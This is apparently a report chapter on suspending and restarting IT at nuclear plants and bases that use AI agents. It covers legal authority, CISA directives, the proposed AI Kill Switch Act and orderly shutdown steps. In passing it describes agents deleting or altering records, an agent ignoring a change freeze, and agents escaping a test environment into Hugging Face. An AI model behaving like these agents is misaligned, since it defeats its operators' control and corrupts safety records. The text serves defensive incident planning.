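Checking whether suspicious activity is planned maintenance takes little time but is easy to forget. CISA advises agencies to have a procedure for this check, and gives the example of a suspected incident that is only an administrator installing updates with remote tools. At a site with agents, staff should also check whether someone has recently given the agent a new task.

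If suspicious activity stops after a narrow response, such as revoking an agent's access, that is only moderately reassuring. An agent that was deleting files will usually stop when it loses its access, but a human intruder may wait a week and return through another account. Staff should monitor systems for longer if they have reason to suspect that a person is directing the agent.

### Common errors of judgement

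Perhaps the easiest mistake is to compare suspension only with doing nothing. With the first set of invented figures and p at 30%, doing nothing costs $60 million on average, suspension $23 million and isolation $11 million. Suspension looks like an excellent decision next to doing nothing, but it costs more than twice as much as isolation. Managers who ask "can we afford not to shut down?" will tend to miss isolation, because the question leaves out every response between the two extremes.

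The opposite mistake is to keep repeating the least disruptive response after it has failed. If staff have revoked three credentials and the deletions continue, they have good evidence that revoking credentials prevents less of the loss than they assumed. A fourth revocation is unlikely to help, and they should move to a wider response.

According to TechTarget, CISA has identified several common mistakes in how organisations respond to intrusions. They block the attacker's servers or reset passwords too early, repair the affected system but not the cause, or discuss the incident over the compromised network. Using that network is worse when the site has AI agents, because an agent that summarises email may read the plan to stop it.

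The advice to revoke an agent's credentials first and the warning about early resets apply to different situations. Staff know which credentials their site's own agent has, so they can cancel them all at once if it misbehaves. But if a human intruder may hold passwords that nobody has identified, resetting only a few passwords warns the intruder and leaves the rest in use. If staff can't tell which situation they are in, they can revoke the agent's credentials and delay the general reset until they know more. This might alert an intruder who was using the agent, but leaving the agent's access in place is usually riskier.

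Staff under pressure may also choose the response they have practised over the one that fits the incident. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* can give them more options, because it takes a description of an intruder's actions and lists suitable countermeasures. It is a web application, so staff should export the list before they cut the site's outside connections.

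## Ordering, carrying out and ending a suspension

The operator of a nuclear plant can suspend the plant's IT without permission. Outsiders have narrower powers. In the United States, the nuclear regulator can act on the plant's licence, while CISA, the national cyber agency, can only advise the operator. An AI supplier can stop its model but can't switch off a customer's computers. At a military base, the decision may belong to several commanders, because the units there often use networks that the base doesn't run.

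### Who can order a suspension

| Who | What they can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Suspension of any or all of the site's own IT | No control over suppliers' servers |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Changes to a plant's licence, or its suspension, at once if safety requires | Unlikely to know which of a plant's servers to switch off |
| Military command | Disconnection of its units' systems | No direct control over contractors' own networks |
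| CISA | Disconnection of systems at civilian federal agencies | No power over private plants or national security systems |
| AI supplier | Suspension of one customer's account, or of a model for everyone | Can't reach scripts already running at the site |

A suspension can conflict with a plant's licence, for example by making a required record unavailable. In an emergency, NRC rules let a plant depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would work. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The exception wouldn't cover a departure made only to save the plant's archive of work orders. The plant must also notify the NRC within an hour of discovering a cyber attack that has harmed safety, security or emergency functions, so it needs a working phone.

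US Cyber Command can give orders across the Pentagon's networks. In 2008, the military banned USB drives after malware spread to classified systems, and it began to relax the ban only in 2010. A base commander who wants to suspend a shared network should know beforehand which units use it and who can speak for each at night.

The site's plan should name a person on every shift who can order a suspension, because an agent that can empty an archive in 100 minutes may finish before staff can reach an executive. At Colonial Pipeline, a supervisor in the control centre ordered the pipeline shut down.

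### Emergency directives

CISA's emergency directives are binding on civilian federal agencies. Three of them required agencies to disconnect equipment.

| Directive | What agencies had to disconnect | Time allowed | Condition for reconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Affected versions of Orion, a network management program that intruders had altered at its source | None; agencies had to report by noon the next day | CISA's instruction to rebuild and reinstall |
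| Ivanti, January 2024 | Two products that control remote and network access | About two days | Factory reset, update, new keys and passwords |
| F5, October 2025 | Internet-facing devices that the maker no longer supported | Deadlines of one to two weeks for updating other F5 products | None, because agencies had to retire the devices |

Each directive named particular products, and none required an agency to suspend all its IT, although the SolarWinds intruders had been inside some networks for months. The Ivanti directive did not require a private nuclear plant with the same equipment to disconnect it, though doing so would have been wise.

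### The advice to patch PHP or go offline

The warnings about PHP in October 2026 began as advice. When the fixes came out on 21 October, CISA and the NSA told organisations to install them immediately and to take offline any system they couldn't update. According to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said only that organisations "should consider" taking such systems offline, and CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber response team, suggested isolating them from public networks.

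Five days later, CISA turned part of the advice into an order. It gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix the flaws and check affected systems for signs of a break-in, MeriTalk reports. Taking systems offline remained a recommendation, but an agency that couldn't update its software had few other ways to meet the deadline.

At first, many owners neither installed the fixes nor disconnected their services. About a week after the flaws became public, the scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services that still ran a vulnerable version, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Of the services that reveal their version, only about a quarter ran a fixed version. The true share was probably higher, since some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number. The count also misses any service that its owner had disconnected. Some governments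 and large companies shut down their websites while they installed the fixes, according to UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*.

The agencies were right not to wait for proof of successful attacks. CISA had seen no exploitation when it gave its advice, and confirmed exploitation on 26 October. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts as early as 17 October. But the advice concerned PHP systems and gave priority to those that face the internet. A plant can lose its public website for a day with little harm. If its work permit software also uses PHP but only staff on site can reach it, the plant has more reason to keep that software running while it prepares the update. The NSA's trouble with NSANet is a reason to test such an update on one server first.

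### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would let the federal government order an AI company to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before newly elected members take office on 3 January, because otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, failed to advance in September when Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

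The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

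After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, and warn users where practicable. The company could ask for the order to be reconsidered within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would carry out the shutdown itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

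Under the bill, a system that pursues an unintended goal would count as an incident even if it caused no damage. This includes disobeying its operator "in a context relating to critical infrastructure", so a plant's maintenance agent that ignored a freeze on changes might qualify. A proportionate order might then only suspend the plant's account, which the plant could do faster itself. The power would be more useful against a stray agent, because its victim has no account to suspend.

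But the bill might not have covered the stray agents that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of excluded testing, as taking place in a controlled environment.

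Critics also doubt that an order would come in time. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against an intrusion. The July incident supports his view, because OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the intrusion, and officials can't send an order until somebody knows which company should receive it. The objection is weaker against the duty to maintain working stop controls, which a company could use without waiting for an order. Thierer also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum.

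Cutting the electricity to a model's data centre would be no quicker. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials might not know where the agent was running, and backup generators could keep it going. The paper reports two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

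### Stopping a model and stopping a site's IT

Even if the bill passes, a plant could not rely on it to protect its records, because stopping a model is different from suspending the site's IT systems.

| | Stopping the model | Suspending the site's IT |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The AI supplier | The site |
| Which agents stop | Those that use the model, at every customer it is cut off from | Those that run on the site's machines |
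| What may continue | Scripts, queued orders, agents that use another model | The model elsewhere, and the site's cloud accounts |
| Who loses a service | Possibly thousands of unrelated customers | The site's staff and the organisations that rely on them |

A site can also lose its agent because of a problem elsewhere. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu argues that the episode shows the need for his bill because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown.

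A graduated suspension order might have spared most users. The bill would require the government to consider whether its shutdown rules could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it wouldn't guarantee that a plant kept its AI service. A plant whose staff can do an agent's work by hand is prepared for losing the agent to a shutdown order as well as for a misbehaving agent.

### The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic

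The Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's products is the main public case of a government removing an AI supplier from its defence systems. The Pentagon's case did not depend on an agent having damaged a network. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

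The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic called the designation arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. It asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

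Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the first designation was unlawful and was retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court found that the Act does not require malicious intent, though the dissenting judge thought it does. The court also saw no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

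Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until the court decides otherwise.

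The removal was slow compared with an emergency suspension. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities was 30 September, almost seven months after the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors don't have to remove the products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

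The government also kept using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for government customers, after the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) criticises the court for treating this use as limited. The continued use may mean that the risk was less urgent than the Pentagon claimed, or that the Pentagon couldn't replace the product quickly. If it couldn't, any site that depends on one supplier should worry about having the same problem.

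A base preparing for such an order would have to list every product that uses the supplier's models, including products from other companies. The same list would help in an emergency, when staff need to know which tools will stop working if they cancel the supplier's access.

### Shutting down in order

Suppose a plant has three connected AI agents, and staff find an intruder in two administrator accounts. They try to isolate the worst-affected network segment, but this fails. The person in charge orders a suspension at 2 a.m., while the reactor is at full power.

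1. Operators put the physical process in a safe state. They finish or halt any test that relies on the office network. A steady reactor may be safer left running than shut down in a hurry, since it needs cooling either way. If nobody can confirm that the OT is separate, operators prepare for an orderly shutdown. At a base, this step might mean landing aircraft and finishing fuel transfers.
2. Staff move to manual work and backup communications. They print the open work permits and compare them with the tags on the valves, since an agent may have changed the records. They stop discussing the incident by email and use radios or dedicated phones.
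3. An administrator revokes the agents' credentials, including those for outside cloud services. It is best to do this before anyone cuts the internet connection. Otherwise, the administrator needs a clean laptop with a mobile connection.
4. Technicians isolate the network by cutting its links to the internet, suppliers and contractors, and then the links between segments. Unplugging a cable is safer than changing a firewall rule if the intruder may control the firewall.
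5. Investigators preserve evidence. They pause virtual machines, save their memory and copy the logs to storage that they then disconnect. They also ask the AI supplier to keep its record of what the agents read and did.
6. Technicians shut systems down in dependency order, so that each one goes off before the systems it relies on. The planning software goes first, then its database, then the storage underneath. The servers that check logins go near the end, because administrators need them to reach everything else.
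7. Staff confirm that the agents have stopped. They try the old credentials against each cloud service, as in a stand-down drill, and ask suppliers whether any requests arrived after the cut-off.

Different people can do the first three steps at the same time. If an agent is deleting records every second, the administrator should revoke its credentials immediately, unless physical equipment depends on the agent.

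Preserving evidence can slow down a suspension. The SolarWinds directive required agencies with the right skills to copy memory and disks before disconnecting the software, and the others to disconnect it immediately. A plant could use the same rule on a night shift. If a script is still deleting files on an isolated machine and nobody on site can pause the script, staff should switch the machine off, even though this erases its memory.

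| Step | How it can fail | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Nobody can say whether the OT is separate | A current network drawing in the control room |
| Manual work | The printed procedures are two versions old | A named person who replaces them after each change |
| Credentials | A cancelled token works until it expires | A way to block it at each receiving service |
| Isolation | A contractor's forgotten modem keeps a link open | A yearly search for unlisted connections |
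| Evidence | The supplier deletes its logs on schedule | A contract that requires it to keep them on request |
| Shutdown | The login servers go off first and lock administrators out | A printed shutdown order and sealed emergency passwords |
| Confirmation | The monitoring is off, so silence looks like success | Checks from outside the site's network |

### Running the equipment on its own

During a suspension, the OT has to run without the office network. In July 2020, the NSA and CISA advised operators to plan for manual operation in case they lost their control systems or had to switch them off. In May 2025, CISA and other US agencies added that operators should routinely test their manual controls, standby systems and ability to run in isolation. Since the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration has required operators of critical US pipelines to divide their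 networks so that the OT can keep running safely if the IT is compromised.

A separate OT network may still depend on the office network. A control system might get its clock signal from an office server or check its software licence there once a week. Such a system may work normally when the plant cuts the link for an hour as a test, then fail on the sixth day of a real suspension. A longer test during a planned equipment shutdown, or a written list of everything that crosses the link, would be more likely to reveal these dependencies.

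Manual skills are harder to check than connections. If a plant has five crews and holds one drill a year with whichever crew is on shift, each crew practises about once every five years. New staff may never have filled in a paper permit, so any trial day run on paper should include them.

### Restarting the systems

A restart usually takes longer than a shutdown. If a site has 200 servers and each needs 15 minutes of checks, four people need 12 and a half hours even if nothing goes wrong. Servers that have run for years may also fail to restart, as some of the NSA's systems did after the PHP update.

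The tools for repairing a network may depend on that network. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance cut off Facebook's data centres for about six hours. According to the company, the failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers needed to fix it, and the data centres' physical security slowed the people sent to work on site. A plant could have the same problem if it keeps the instructions for restarting a server only on that server.

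Technicians begin the restart with the identity systems, which hold the accounts and check every login. An intruder who still controls these systems can gain access to each server as it comes back online. In the Ivanti case, CISA told agencies to reset the passwords of affected accounts twice. Microsoft's login system has a central account that signs everyone's login tickets. The system accepts both the current and previous passwords of that account, so a forged ticket can still work after a single reset.

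A site without a clean copy of its identity systems may not be able to restart at all. The shipping company Maersk came close to this in 2017, when the NotPetya malware wiped nearly all of its roughly 150 identity servers. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that one survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk had backups of many other servers, but they were of little use without the identity servers.

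The site then restores its data from copies older than the compromise, which may have begun long before anyone noticed it. Suppose an agent at a plant starts changing maintenance records on 1 September and staff notice on 21 September. If the plant keeps daily backups for 14 days, they all contain some of the changes. A monthly copy from 31 August is clean, but it lacks 21 days of genuine work, or 840 reports at 40 a day. Staff can load the old copy beside the current one and compare them to see what changed and keep the genuine reports.

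A site cannot rely on its backups if the agent could write to them. Plants commonly give backup software wide access, and an agent with an administrator account may be able to delete old copies or shorten how long the software keeps them. It cannot do this to a copy on a disconnected drive. Sites should practise restoring from such a copy, because many find out whether it works only when they need it.

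### Checking what the agent changed

Database logs can show which records an agent's account changed, provided that the agent couldn't alter the logs. Suppose the account changed 6,000 records and engineers check 300 of them at random. If 1% of the changed records are wrong, the engineers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they find none, there are probably fewer than 60 wrong records. That may be acceptable in records of office furniture, but engineers should check every changed record for safety equipment, such as safety pumps.

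They also need a source that the agent couldn't change, such as the manufacturer's paper manual or the technician's signed form.

The plant also has to enter the jobs it recorded on paper during the suspension into its planning software. At 20 finished jobs a day, a two-week suspension leaves 280 to enter. Until then, the software will show those jobs as open, and a planner may send a mechanic to repair a pump that a colleague has already repaired. The plant should finish entering the jobs for each system before planners rely on that system again.

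### Bringing back users and agents

Users should return in groups, as they did on NSANet. Facebook also restored its services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic could have caused new crashes. A plant might readmit 20 maintenance planners first and monitor the system for a few hours before readmitting the engineers. Small groups also make an intruder easier to spot, because a login from someone who hasn't been readmitted is suspicious.

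Agents return last after a suspension. If they came back sooner, they would be working on records that people haven't finished checking, and staff would struggle to separate new errors from old ones. The plant therefore has to wait for their help, even though it will have hundreds of paper records to type in and a long queue of delayed jobs, which is the sort of work it bought the agents to do.

Before an agent returns, the site should identify and remove the permission or instruction that allowed the harm. The agent then starts with new credentials and less access than before, perhaps read-only access to a copy of the records. It also has to pass a new stand-down drill. If nobody can explain what happened, the site has little basis for deciding which permissions are safe to give back, and the work should stay with people.

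### Agreeing when the suspension ends

A suspension can drag on because nobody has agreed what would end it. The security team can't prove that no intruder remains, so it always has a reason to wait longer. Maintenance managers who see the backlog growing may reconnect a system on their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2016 guide to recovering from cyber incidents advises organisations to define in advance the milestones for ending a recovery.

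The SolarWinds and Ivanti directives show two ways to end a suspension. After SolarWinds, agencies had to wait for CISA's instruction before they could reconnect the affected servers. The Ivanti directive listed the steps that an agency had to complete, so each agency could plan its own reconnection. A list is usually better for a site, because staff can see how much work is left. A decision by one authority makes more sense while nobody knows how the intruder got in.

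A plant's list might look like this:

| Condition | Evidence | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have no access | Every old credential fails in a test | Security officer |
| The identity systems are clean | Rebuilt servers run for 48 hours without an unexplained administrator login | IT manager |
| The data are sound | Engineers have checked all changed records of safety equipment | Head of engineering |
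| The site can stop again | Staff have rehearsed a second shutdown on the restored systems | Shift manager |

The 48 hours are a compromise, because a patient intruder could wait longer, but a plant that waits until it is certain will never restart. The plant can reduce the risk by ending the suspension one system at a time. For example, it could restore the work permit software on the fourth day and keep email and outside connections off for another week.

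The person who ordered the suspension should review it at a fixed time each day and record which conditions for ending it are still unmet. If the same condition is unmet after several days, that person has to decide whether to assign more people to it or accept a weaker test. If a regulator or command ordered the suspension, the site should ask for the conditions in writing on the first day, because some of the required evidence may be gone a week later.
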